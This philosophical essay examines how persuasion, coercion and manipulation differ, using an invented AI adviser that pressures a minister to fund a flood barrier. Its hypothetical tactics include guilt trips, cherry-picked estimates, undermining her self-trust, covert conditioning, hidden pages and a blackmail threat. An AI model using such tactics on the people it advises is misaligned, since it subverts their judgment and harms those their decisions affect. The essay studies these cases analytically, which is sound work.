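# Rational persuasion and manipulation when AI systems advise decision-makers

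## Persuasion, manipulation and coercion: the basic distinctions

Philosophers usually sort the ways people influence one another into three kinds. *Rational persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons that the person can weigh and reject. *Coercion* means getting someone to act by force, or by threats too serious to defy. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither of these and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Most examples in the literature involve doctors, advertisers, politicians and lovers, but an AI system that advises a minister, a general or a chief executive can influence that person in much the same ways.

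Take an invented case. A minister has to decide whether to fund a flood barrier for a coastal city, and she is reluctant. The barrier costs a great deal, the builders won't finish it before she leaves office, and she would rather spend the money on hospitals. Her AI adviser believes, on good evidence, that the city needs the barrier. It has told her so once and failed to move her. It might now do any of the following:

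- Give her the full hydrology report, margins of error included, and answer her questions about it.
- Quote the damage estimate at the very top of the report's range and keep quiet about the rest of the range.
- Mention the people who drowned in the last flood every time the barrier comes up, until she feels responsible for them.
- Tell her that her cabinet colleagues will despise her if she refuses.
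- Remind her of technical questions she has got wrong, so that she stops trusting her own judgment and leans on the adviser's.
- Tell her that it will send her private messages to a newspaper unless she signs.

Handing over the report is plainly fine, while the threat about the messages is blackmail and plainly wrong. The other four adapt a list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in which Irving has failed to persuade Tonya by argument and turns to charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging and similar tactics. According to the entry, all ten of his tactics could reasonably be called manipulation, though the details can change the verdict. For example, if Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

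So it matters what the minister did. Suppose she cut the maintenance budget the year before the old embankment failed. Then she has something to feel guilty about, and an adviser that mentions the cut is arguably pointing to a fact that bears on the decision. If the embankment failed before she entered politics, the adviser is stirring up guilt she has no reason to feel.

### Reasons and threats

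Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, compares two cases. Rick, a charity worker, asks Valerie for a donation and points out her moral reasons to help people in need. Cody tells her to choose between her money and her life. Both men are open about wanting her money, and neither is manipulating her. Rick is trying to persuade her, while Cody is trying to coerce her.

In the flood case, persuasion leaves the minister free to say no. She could read the hydrology report, accept every number in it and still prefer the hospitals, and the adviser would have done nothing wrong. Medical ethicists have done much of the work on these categories, because whether a patient's consent to treatment is valid depends on how the doctor obtained it. Their standard view is that influence by reason and argument is always permissible. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, notes that this view requires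 the influencer to believe the reasons are true. An adviser that handed over a report it knew to be faulty would not meet this condition, however good the argument seemed.

Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, from "volitional" coercion, in which the coercer arranges things so that the victim must do as demanded to avoid some harm. An adviser that works through text can use only the volitional type, which usually means making threats. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she doesn't comply, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does. Both definitions leave open the baseline for judging whether she is worse or better off.

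The philosopher Robert Nozick called the point of comparison the *baseline*, which could be either the normal course of events or the morally required one. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morally ought to happen. Nozick chose whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline, so the slave is facing a threat. Critics have attacked this reliance on the recipient's preference, but the idea of a baseline is still useful. Suppose the minister's adviser always prepares her for questions in parliament and now says it will stop doing so unless she funds the barrier. That is a threat by either baseline. If the adviser instead proposes some extra service in return for her signature, it is making an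 offer.

An adviser that accurately tells a minister "Without the barrier the city will flood" doesn't coerce her, even though the warning may frighten her more than a threat would. Kiener reports that nearly all theorists assume coercion comes from people and not from mere circumstances, and here the danger comes from the river.

Some threats put *pressure* on a person without coercing her. If the adviser stops preparing the minister for parliament, some sessions will go badly, but she can go back to her civil servants. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, set the threshold for coercion at incentives so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist them. Whether the threat to send her messages to a newspaper meets that threshold depends on what the messages contain.

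Theorists also disagree about whether coercion has to be illegitimate. Some say it does, so an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, but one who says "do your job or I will fire you" doesn't. Some of them add that a threat can be illegitimate even if the threatened act is acceptable in itself, because it is tied to an unrelated demand, as in blackmail. If the messages show that the minister took a bribe, somebody probably ought to report her, but it would still be wrong to demand a flood barrier in exchange for silence. Others point to the police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which seems both coercive and justified. Defining coercion only by force and by threats too serious to defy agrees with the second view, and leaves open whether a given act of coercion is wrong. This fits the observation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*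 that few people think coercion is always unjustified, since no society could do without some of it. The same entry uses the word narrowly, excluding mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling.

Coercion is also easy to notice. The legal scholar Sunstein observes in *Manipulation* that coercion usually depends on transparency, because a threat works only on someone who has understood it. The minister who hears about the newspaper knows what the adviser is doing to her, but she may not know that it picked the highest damage estimate.

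### The space in between

A simple definition of manipulation is all influence that falls between giving reasons and making threats. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King defined it roughly this way in a 1986 book on informed consent, and their scheme became the predominant one in medical ethics. Blumenthal-Barby objects that this definition is far too broad. Under it, a professor who promises extra credit for attending a lecture would be manipulating her students, and a man who compliments his wife to cheer her up after a bad day would be manipulating her.

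Someone who dresses well for a job interview hopes to make an impression, but one good suit on one morning is little evidence of what that person is like the rest of the year. If the suit helps, it does so by something other than reasons, yet it would be odd to call it manipulation. Graphic pictures of what smoking does, or of what happens to people who text while driving, may tell viewers nothing new, but they aren't obviously manipulative either. A photograph of a submerged car on a sign beside a flooded road seems similar, since drivers already know that water is dangerous and the picture makes the danger harder to ignore. Such warnings are open to dispute, though, and Sunstein includes frightening cigarette packets among eight cases where he asks readers which are manipulative.

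Todd suggests two reasons why wearing cologne on a date might seem innocent, and both apply fairly well to the interview suit. The man isn't relying on any special knowledge of the woman he is meeting. And anyone who agrees to a date knows that the other person will probably try to look and smell attractive, so she can't complain afterwards that he tricked her. Neither reason applies to the minister's adviser, which may know her habits and worries in detail, and which she consults to get advice rather than to be charmed.

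Blumenthal-Barby thinks most people wouldn't mind a shopkeeper who arranges a display so that customers notice the expensive goods. They may well mind a doctor who describes a cancer risk in relative terms because that makes the patient more likely to take a drug. People expect this kind of influence from a shopkeeper but not from a doctor. An adviser to a minister seems much more like the doctor, which suggests that some influence people would accept in a shop is out of place in a minister's office.

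Some influence in the middle ground may also be objectionable without being manipulation. Todd borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travellers to Minsk when they have asked for Pinsk. Todd's intuition is that the travellers would feel duped but probably not manipulated, because the lie exploits only a general readiness to trust directions. Some theorists disagree and treat every deception as a kind of manipulation. If the adviser invented a flood forecast, people could agree that it had done something seriously wrong but disagree about whether the lie was manipulation.

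Someone can also get a decision out of the minister without changing her mind about the barrier. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, separates *psychological* manipulation, which works on the target's state of mind, from *situational* manipulation, which changes the target's circumstances. Another of Rudinow's stories contains both. Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, and the admitting officer turns him away. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make a scene, does so, and returns with police officers who suggest that the clinic keep him overnight. He has changed what the police believe, but the admitting officer, who heard the plan in advance, gives in because Smith has left no workable alternative. An adviser who helps draft bills could do something similar by attaching the barrier to a budget that the minister needs to pass. Philosophers haven't settled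 whether the two kinds are one phenomenon. The psychological kind more closely resembles giving reasons, since both work by changing what the minister thinks or feels about the barrier.

### Which influences, and how bad

Suppose two of the minister's officials discover that the adviser has been appealing to her guilt. One says that this is manipulation and has to stop. The other agrees that it's manipulation but wants it to continue because the flood barrier will save lives. A third colleague thinks that talking about the dead is a fair reminder of what floods do and isn't manipulation.

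The colleague disagrees with the other two about the *identification question*, which asks which influences count as manipulation. The first two disagree with each other about the *evaluation question*, which asks whether, when and why manipulation is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, which supplies these names, also shows how an answer to one question can make an answer to the other implausible. If every influence besides rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation, and manipulation is absolutely wrong, then it's wrong to dress up for an interview. Few people would accept that, so one of the two claims must be rejected.

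Philosophers have mostly declined to make wrongness part of the meaning of "manipulation", as it is part of the meaning of "murder", although doing so would save effort. Allen Wood argues that moral argument does better when words like "manipulation" refer to facts about a situation, so that people can establish the facts first and then say what is bad about them. Sunstein agrees. He contrasts "manipulative" with words such as "cruel", which already express condemnation, and thinks it possible to say what manipulation is before judging any instance of it. This departs somewhat from ordinary speech, since someone who calls a colleague manipulative is nearly always complaining. Saying that people *usually* find manipulation objectionable keeps that connotation and still allows the second official to make her case. Most philosophers would at least consider it, since few hold that manipulation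 is always wrong.

Blumenthal-Barby goes further and doubts that these labels should affect how we morally judge an influence. She imagines two doctors who each show a patient the same vivid video of what may happen without surgery. One humbly believes the video will help the patient appreciate the stakes. The other thinks the patient is an idiot who couldn't follow the reasons but will respond to fear. Each patient senses the doctor's attitude. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but she finds only the second ethically problematic, because it damages the relationship between doctor and patient. Her example is good evidence that sorting influences by mechanism won't settle whether they are ethical. The sorting may still be useful, because someone who has to decide what an adviser may do to a minister will want to know the options before ranking them.

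### Everyday and global manipulation

In the literature on free will, "manipulation" means something much more drastic. Todd describes neuroscientists who secretly put a chip in Jones's brain and use it to give him desires by remote control. The Stanford entry on manipulation calls this *global* manipulation, a radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, typically by brain engineering, brainwashing or supernatural means. Irving's guilt trips and sulks are *ordinary* manipulation.

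Philosophers invented the drastic cases to test *compatibilism*, the view that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* sets out the best-known version, Derk Pereboom's four-case argument. In the first case, manipulators stimulate an agent's brain directly, moment by moment, and he commits a murder. In the second, they program him long in advance and then leave him alone. In the third, strict childhood indoctrination has the same effect. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine every event. Pereboom claims that the agent isn't responsible in the first case, that there is no relevant difference between any case and the next, and that he therefore isn't responsible in the fourth. Some compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases. Others,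 such as Harry Frankfurt, accept that a thoroughly manipulated agent can still be responsible.

Judging the flood-barrier case doesn't require settling any of this. Nobody has reprogrammed the minister, so she still has her own values and can argue back. If she gives in to a guilt trip, most people would still hold her answerable for the decision, perhaps with some allowance. Few philosophers have explored how far ordinary manipulation reduces freedom on a smaller scale. An adviser that chose everything a minister read for fifteen years would fall somewhere between Irving's case and Pereboom's third, and it's hard to say at what point it would stop being an adviser.

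### Why an AI adviser makes this harder

Human advisers have long flattered and frightened the powerful. With an AI adviser, there may also be a large *capability gap*, a difference in knowledge, speed and skill between the system and the person it advises. A minister who can't check a flood model herself may also be unable to tell a fair summary of it from a slanted one. In some experiments, AI systems have already been more persuasive than human experts. The conversations can also be private. Several officials usually read a civil servant's memo and may object to it, whereas a minister may be the only person who reads her exchange with an AI system. Her decisions also affect millions of people. A shopper who falls for a sales trick mostly loses her own money, but if the adviser pushes the minister into the wrong decision about the barrier, the people who live behind it suffer most of the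 harm.

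## Manipulation as bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning

Someone who gives reasons works through the listener's own judgment, so it's natural to think that a manipulator bypasses or corrupts that judgment. Philosophers have developed versions of this idea that range from very literal to fairly loose. The same behavior by the minister's AI adviser could count as manipulation on one version but not on another.

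### Getting around reasoning altogether

An influence literally bypasses someone's reasoning if it changes her behaviour without any input from her deliberation. The usual examples are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning. If a hidden message could make people fetch a Coke without thinking, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, popular accounts of these techniques almost certainly exaggerate their power wildly, so the clearest examples are largely imaginary.

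The philosopher Eric Cave also counts appeals to motives that the target doesn't know she has as manipulation. Suppose the minister badly wants to outdo her predecessor but doesn't realize it, and the adviser keeps bringing up the bridge her predecessor opened. Cave would call this "motive manipulation", though he doesn't claim that all manipulation works this way.

An AI adviser can rarely bypass the minister's reasoning in the literal sense, because nearly everything it does reaches her as text that she reads and thinks about. It might be able to condition her by replying quickly and warmly whenever she spoke well of the barrier, and slowly and flatly whenever she mentioned hospitals. After some months she might find the barrier more pleasant to think about without knowing why, though it is unclear whether this would work on a real minister. The adviser's more obvious options, such as playing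 on her guilt or making her doubt herself, all leave her deliberating, even if badly. A definition that counts only literal bypassing as manipulation is too narrow, because it excludes all of these.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a case in which the manipulator needs his targets to reason. Jones is running for US president and can't win without substantial support from religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture when arguing for his platform in public. Privately, he is very sceptical about the existence of God, the truth of Scripture and these voters' other religious beliefs. Some religious conservatives vote for him because of the quotations.

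Gorin finds it plausible that Jones has manipulated these voters. But Jones relies on them to notice his references to Scripture, conclude that he is like them in a way that matters, and treat this as a reason to vote for him. If he thought they couldn't draw that conclusion, he wouldn't quote Scripture.

The adviser could do much the same with a devout minister by quoting the parable of the man who built his house on sand and writing as though it shared her faith. She would reason that an adviser who shares her worldview is probably right about the barrier too. If the adviser instead said that the parable might matter to her given her beliefs, it would be much closer to offering her a reason.

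One could reply that Jones *subverts* the voters' reasoning without bypassing it, because they probably wouldn't vote for him if they knew more about him. This seems right, but we still need to explain what subverting someone's reasoning involves.

### Hidden influence

One answer is that the manipulator hides what he is doing. Alan Ware, a political theorist, suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Alan Strudler makes the narrower claim that it is *sufficient* for manipulation that someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that works only because she is unaware of it.

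Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an early draft, borrows a story from Carol Rovane that fits all three. You always take your umbrella on days when your housemates take theirs. I want you to take it today, for my own amusement, so I remove every umbrella but yours from the stand by the door. You notice that the others are gone, infer that your housemates expect rain, and take your umbrella. I have said nothing, and you have reasoned sensibly from what you saw. Similarly, an adviser that compiled the minister's daily reading could slip in a few articles about foreign flood barriers and let her conclude that every other government was building one.

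This view is appealing partly because it would clearly separate manipulation from coercion and persuasion, which both have to work in the open. A persuader, as Jongepier and Klenk point out in *Online manipulation* (2022), needs people to see his reasons. The view would also explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. If being autonomous requires reflecting critically on what influences you, you can't be fully autonomous about an influence you haven't noticed.

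But when the adviser is much more capable than the minister, the hidden-influence view may count far too many things as manipulation. Suppose she asks for a two-page summary of the hydrology report and gets a fair one. The adviser chose each phrase from many alternatives, and it knows better than she does how readers like her respond to them. It wrote that the city has about one chance in four of flooding over thirty years, when it could have written one in a hundred each year. Both are accurate, but she can't tell why it preferred the first and couldn't easily find out. On Ware's definition, she doesn't fully understand how the adviser is influencing her, so even this fair summary is manipulation, and so is almost everything else it writes.

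Defenders of the view could say that the influence isn't hidden, because the minister knows that she is reading a summary and that the adviser wrote it to inform her. People rarely know why a human colleague chose one word over another, and nobody calls that manipulation. This reply is reasonable for ordinary colleagues but weaker for an adviser that can predict the effect of each phrase, because then the choice of words may be what changes her mind.

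Strudler's version copes better. If the adviser explained every choice it had made in the fair summary, she would presumably believe the summary just as much as before, so the summary doesn't work *only because* she is unaware of those choices. The umbrella trick, on the other hand, would fail as soon as I explained it. (The same thought lies behind disclosure as a practical test.)

The hidden-influence view also excludes some cases of manipulation. The adviser might bring up the barrier at the start of every briefing, say each time that it is trying to get her signature, and continue for four months until she signs to get some peace. It would have hidden nothing from her, yet people commonly call this manipulative, along with peer pressure and guilt trips, which can be just as obvious. Jongepier and Klenk add that internet users complain about manipulative advertisements that they have noticed.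 If manipulation were hidden by definition, those users would be misusing the word.

They also consider what a defender might say back:

- Perhaps open pressure is really coercion. But the minister could have ignored the adviser or switched it off, so this stretches "coercion" a long way.
- Perhaps a manipulator only has to *intend* to hide what he is doing, and may fail at it. That covers a clumsy advertiser, but not an adviser that announces its purpose every morning.
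- Perhaps there are two ways of knowing. Someone on a first date may know, in a detached way, that the other person is working on her, and lose hold of this while she is enthralled. The same could happen to a minister in a long late-night conversation with her adviser. It doesn't describe nagging, which she is aware of the whole time.

Strudler can accept the nagging case because he never said that all manipulation is hidden. I think his more limited claim is about as strong as a claim about covertness can be. Jongepier and Klenk list opacity among the "aggravating factors" that can make manipulation more effective or harder to resist, whether or not manipulation requires it. Similarly, a magic trick is much less likely to fool someone who has seen how it's done.

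### Hidden intentions

Alternatively, the target may see the influence but not the influencer's aim. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to get someone to want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks she wants, by methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. One of the opening cases in *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield 2020) is a lobbying organisation that prints its marketing to look like utility bills so that people will pay attention to it. The recipients see the envelope but don't realise that a lobbyist sent it.

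Gorin gives a subtler example. Carlos, who has had a worrying performance review, tells his boss, Lucinda, at the company's holiday party that her restructuring of the distribution system was brilliant. He believes this, but he would have said it even if he had thought her incompetent, because all he wants is for her to like him. Lucinda is mistaken only about why he complimented her.

This view handles two versions of the adviser fairly sensibly. If its official job is neutral briefing but it quietly campaigns for the barrier, it is manipulating the minister. If the government set it up to argue for flood defences and it says so, she knows she is listening to an advocate and can discount what it tells her. But Whitfield's wording doesn't seem to cover an adviser that starts campaigning before the minister has any view about the barrier, because that adviser wouldn't be moving her away from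 anything she wanted, however well it hid its purpose.

Cases of open manipulation are a problem here as well. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of wanting it. In a nastier case from Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse. After a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the job. He still seems to have manipulated her, even though he was open about what he wanted.

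Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny his intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether manipulation requires even this, since nagging seems no less effective or manipulative when the nagger can't deny what he wants.

### Non-rational influence

Joseph Raz says that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals." A case that Gorin takes from Cave illustrates the contrast. A man has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre with a friend. On the way, he triggers the friend's compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play, as he planned. The friend still had the option of going to the theatre, but his compulsion overrode his decision to go.

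On the simplest reading, manipulation is any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. This definition fits cases of open manipulation well, since the influence counts whether or not the friend notices it. It also covers the adviser that makes the minister feel guilty about a flood she had nothing to do with.

But defining manipulation as bypassing a person's reasoning covers too much. Moral persuasion often involves asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do, as appeals to the Golden Rule do, and it may work more through feeling than through facts. If the adviser asked the minister to imagine raising her own children behind the old embankment, it would be making a similar appeal, and few people would call that manipulation merely because she felt something.

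A defender could widen the idea of reason so that some emotions count as rational. Jongepier and Klenk note that philosophers have long regarded anger at an injustice, for example, as a rational response. But we would then need a way to tell rational emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is very nearly what the definition was meant to provide. Raz's word "perverts" raises the same difficulty, because we can't recognise a perverted decision without some idea of a healthy one.

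### Failing to track reasons

More recent writers try to supply that idea by examining how an influence affects a person's ability to respond to reasons. Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. This definition avoids the problem with the Golden Rule, because imagining other people's lives usually improves deliberation.

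Gorin focuses on the influencer and proposes that manipulation is a process of influence that fails to *track* reasons. Someone who is trying to persuade you rationally wants you to be convinced for the right reasons, so he will normally stop if he realises that his argument is unsound, even if you haven't noticed. A manipulator has no such motive to stop as long as the argument is convincing you.

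A person can manipulate you while giving you good advice. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Nothing went wrong with your reasoning, and you were better informed than before. If you later found the plan in his journal, you could still fairly say that he had been manipulating you. You had good reasons to trust him, but he cared about those reasons only as a means of winning your trust.

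The flood-barrier adviser is a harder case, because it promotes the barrier only if the minister has good reason to fund it. If a new survey showed that the city stood on higher ground than anyone had thought, the adviser would drop its campaign. Gorin calls this sort of influencer a *paternalistic* manipulator. But the adviser's methods don't track reasons. Suppose it has learned that the minister takes risks more seriously when she is sad, so it brings up her late mother before showing her the barrier papers. Her mother has no bearing on the flood risk. Gorin still counts this as manipulation, because the adviser chose the topic purely for its effect on the minister.

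Massimo Renzo's account is the most developed of the group. He says manipulation means intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She can fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The manipulator undermines her by exploiting her capacity to act on reasons, not by bypassing it. This fits Jones rather well. The religious voters are trying to pick a candidate who shares their values, and he uses that effort to get them to pick one who doesn't.

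### Whose reasons?

All of these accounts depend on what counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists objective, subjective, moral and prudential reasons among the candidates, and says the approach is difficult to evaluate until someone chooses between them.

The choice of standard matters a great deal in Gorin's case of Jacques, who believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned properly by his own beliefs and values, so by that standard James didn't subvert his reasoning. But if the standard is the reasons there really were, James exploited a terrible mistake about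 what makes life worth living. Most readers will feel that James manipulated him, which counts in favour of the objective standard.

Now suppose the minister accepts the hydrology report but still prefers the hospitals, because she thinks lives she can save this year matter more than deaths that may never happen. The adviser thinks she is wrong, and we can assume it is right. It keeps mentioning the people who drowned when the embankment failed, although that happened before she entered politics, and eventually she signs because she feels guilty.

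By her own standard, the guilt made her deliberation worse because it led her away from the choice her values supported, so on Hanna's account the adviser manipulated her. By the objective standard, the guilt prevented a serious mistake. If we judge deliberation by its outcome, hers improved, and the adviser didn't manipulate her.

Even "her own reasons" can mean two things. Suppose she has always put flood safety first and is refusing only because she misread a table in the report. She has reason to refuse given what she now believes, but reason to sign given her values and the correct figures. Her prudential reasons may favor refusing whatever the figures are, because the barrier will cost her money now and someone else will open it.

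Renzo's account avoids one awkward result of the objective standard. The minister who signs out of unwarranted guilt has done the right thing for the wrong reason, so the adviser has manipulated her even if the city needs the barrier. But we still have to decide what makes a reason the wrong one. Suppose she loathes the leader of the opposition and thinks anything he opposes is worth doing. The adviser tells her, truthfully, that he opposes the barrier, and she signs. She has acted on an excellent reason by her own standards, but objectively it's a very bad reason for spending public money on a flood barrier, and the adviser knew that when it chose to mention him.

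The minister's own standard allows the adviser to feed her spite. An objective standard that looks only at her decision allows almost anything if the city really does need the barrier, which she may be unable to check. An adviser confident that the city needs the barrier could then be equally confident that it wasn't manipulating her. Applying the objective standard to her grounds as well as her decision, as Renzo's account allows, seems the best of these options. But it gives no clear answer if she signs partly because of the flood risk and partly because of the guilt, as a real minister might well do.

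## Manipulation as trickery, as pressure, or as both

When a minister signs partly because of the flood risk and partly out of guilt, it's hard to say whether she acted on the right reason. It may be easier to examine the guilt. She had nothing to do with the old embankment's failure, and her AI adviser knows it. According to the *trickery* account, the adviser is manipulative because it is trying to give her a *faulty mental state*, meaning a belief, emotion or focus of attention that falls short of the standard for that kind of state.

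Nagging and sulking fit this description less well, because someone can give in to them without being wrong about anything. Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as a kind of pressure. Trickery and pressure don't look much alike, and several writers have tried to explain why one word covers both.

### Iago and the psychological levers

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago sets out to ruin Othello, his commander, by convincing him that his wife, Desdemona, is sleeping with another officer, Cassio. He does much of this through insinuation. When Desdemona's handkerchief turns up in Cassio's possession, Othello is already suspicious and sees it as proof, though he would normally have thought nothing of it. He kills her in a jealous rage.

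Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, uses Iago to show how many things a manipulator can put wrong in someone's mind. He pictures three "psychological levers", each with an ideal setting:

- **Belief.** Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to all those that bear on the decision at hand and to no others.
- **Desire.** Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do.
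- **Emotion.** Emotions should suit the situation, and should make things stand out only as much as they matter.

On this view, someone acts manipulatively if he tries to move another person's levers away from these settings, or further away than they already are. Iago does this to Othello's beliefs, attention and emotions.

The trickery account covers more than deception. In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the target's presumed will. Noggle objects that manipulative appeals to emotion needn't deceive anyone, citing the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voiceover insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often cite the advertisement as a classic example of political manipulation,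 but it's difficult to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. The trickery account can still count it as manipulation if its makers wanted viewers to fear Goldwater more than the makers themselves thought reasonable.

The flood adviser could pull any of these levers without writing a false sentence. It could put the page on cheaper alternatives after nine hundred pages of tidal data, so that the minister never reaches it. Or it could do what Jack does in one of Noggle's examples. Jack and his partner, Jill, are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack brings up the layoffs because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. If the minister holds her constituency by a narrow majority, the adviser could bring that up for the same reason.

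The account also explains why the same tactic can be manipulative in one situation and innocent in another. If you describe starving children vividly so that I give their suffering the weight you think it deserves, you are moving my levers towards their ideal settings, which Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". In Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, baking cookies before an open house so that buyers will like the smell is manipulative, because a good smell is a poor reason to buy a house. It is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie, so a bakery that puts its cookies in an open window is doing nothing wrong.

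Claudia Mills defends a narrower version of the account, on which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. This covers an adviser that quotes a discredited damage estimate as though it were respectable. It doesn't seem to cover the open house, because the seller who bakes cookies isn't offering the buyers any reason.

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's view but thinks it covers too much, including plain lies, for instance. In one of her invented cases about George W. Bush, Dick Cheney gets him to approve an invasion by telling him he is the kind of man who makes tough decisions. This works because Bush is insecure and needs to think of himself as tough. In another case, Karl Rove gets the same approval by telling Bush that appearing tough will get him re-elected. In the example, Rove knows that winning an election is an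 appalling reason to invade a country, but he seems only to have given Bush political advice. Barnhill therefore counts an influence as manipulation only if it makes people fall short in ways that typically don't serve their own interests, or probably won't on this occasion. She says "typically" because manipulation can be good for its target, as when a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine.

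Suppose the adviser truthfully tells the minister that the barrier would win her party three coastal seats, hoping she will sign out of ambition, which it considers a bad motive for spending public money. This is manipulation by Noggle's definition, but probably not by Barnhill's. Her exception gives a natural verdict on Rove, but it is an odd exception to make for public officials, because a minister who becomes too self-interested usually harms other people rather than herself.

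### Faulty by whose standard?

Now suppose the adviser is sincere but wrong. The hydrology report puts the city's chance of flooding over thirty years at about one in four. Because of an error in its data, the adviser takes this to be the chance of a flood this winter and concludes that the minister ought to be terrified. She is calm, so every evening it shows her film of people trapped by the last flood, until she is terrified and then signs.

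Whether the adviser manipulated her depends on the standard used to judge her terror. Judged by the facts, her terror was far out of proportion to a risk of about one in a hundred, so the adviser manipulated her. Jason Hanna favors an objective standard of this kind. Judged by her own standard, the answer depends on what she thinks about fear. If she believes that ministers should always decide calmly, the film would be manipulative even if the river were already rising. Judged by the adviser's standard, the adviser did not manipulate her, because it was trying to make her feel what it thought she should feel.

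Noggle chooses the influencer's standard, for two reasons. The first is a parallel with lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes what he says, not on whether it is true. If manipulation were judged by the facts instead, someone could manipulate you by telling you what he took to be true and relevant. The second is that people would often manipulate without knowing it, and Noggle sees little sense in forbidding something people can't tell they're doing.

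His parallel is more convincing if we reverse the case. The adviser now wrongly believes that the city is safe, but it still tries to get the barrier built, perhaps because somebody designed it to favor large construction projects. It terrifies the minister with the same film. A flood is in fact coming, and terror is the right response. By the objective standard, the minister was not manipulated. That is very hard to accept, because the adviser was trying to mislead her and failed only because it was wrong about the flood.

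Under the influencer's standard, though, sincerity excuses a great deal. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, and neither is a child who sulks because he honestly thinks his wishes matter more than other people's. He says the same of an advertiser who believes in his own non-rational advertisements, a case the philosopher Gillian Brock put to him. He points out that we can still criticize these people for other things. The racist may even be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share his views. Similarly, we could fault the flood adviser for frightening a minister with a number it had failed to check.

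Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks Noggle's account is incomplete because it doesn't make clear whether the influencer has to try to see things from the other person's position before deciding what would be ideal for her. Werner argues that it has to matter whether the influencer's beliefs about what is ideal are valid. An AI adviser might sincerely believe that terror is the ideal state for a minister in flood season without ever considering that she also has hospitals to run. It seems too generous to excuse the adviser because it was sincere.

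Barnhill keeps the manipulator's standard in her draft, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she later suggested that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this question. That seems likely, since one person who hears about the terrified minister will say that the adviser manipulated her by accident, another will say that it made an honest mistake, and both will be speaking normal English.

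Noggle's standard is also difficult to apply from outside. To decide whether Smith has manipulated Jones into anger, we need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones is, and what effect he expects to have. Similarly, an adviser that thinks the minister's fear is at two out of ten and should be at six is counselling her if it aims for six, but manipulating her if it aims for nine. The film could be the same in both cases. Because outsiders seldom know enough to blame or punish manipulators, Noggle concludes that societies should discourage manipulation by teaching people to feel guilty about it, but a minister's office could hardly rely on guilt to restrain an AI system.

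### Only reasons you accept and emotions you share

The political theorist Keith Dowding describes ideal conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy rather than defining manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, two of these conditions are that a persuader may not appeal to reasons he doesn't accept or to emotions he doesn't share. These two conditions would exclude a good deal of trickery.

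The candidate who quotes Scripture to religious voters without believing it breaks the rule about reasons, and so does an adviser that does the same to a devout minister. The sincere but mistaken adviser follows the rule, because it accepts its own flood figures.

Dowding's rule about reasons may be too strict for advisers. Suppose the minister cares about her country's prestige, and the adviser thinks prestige is worthless. The adviser tells her, "You have said that this matters to you, and engineers abroad would admire the barrier." It is appealing to a reason it doesn't accept, but it says that the reason is hers, and part of an adviser's job is to tell people what follows from their own priorities. The rule suits citizens trying to convince one another better than it suits someone whose task is to serve another person's judgment.

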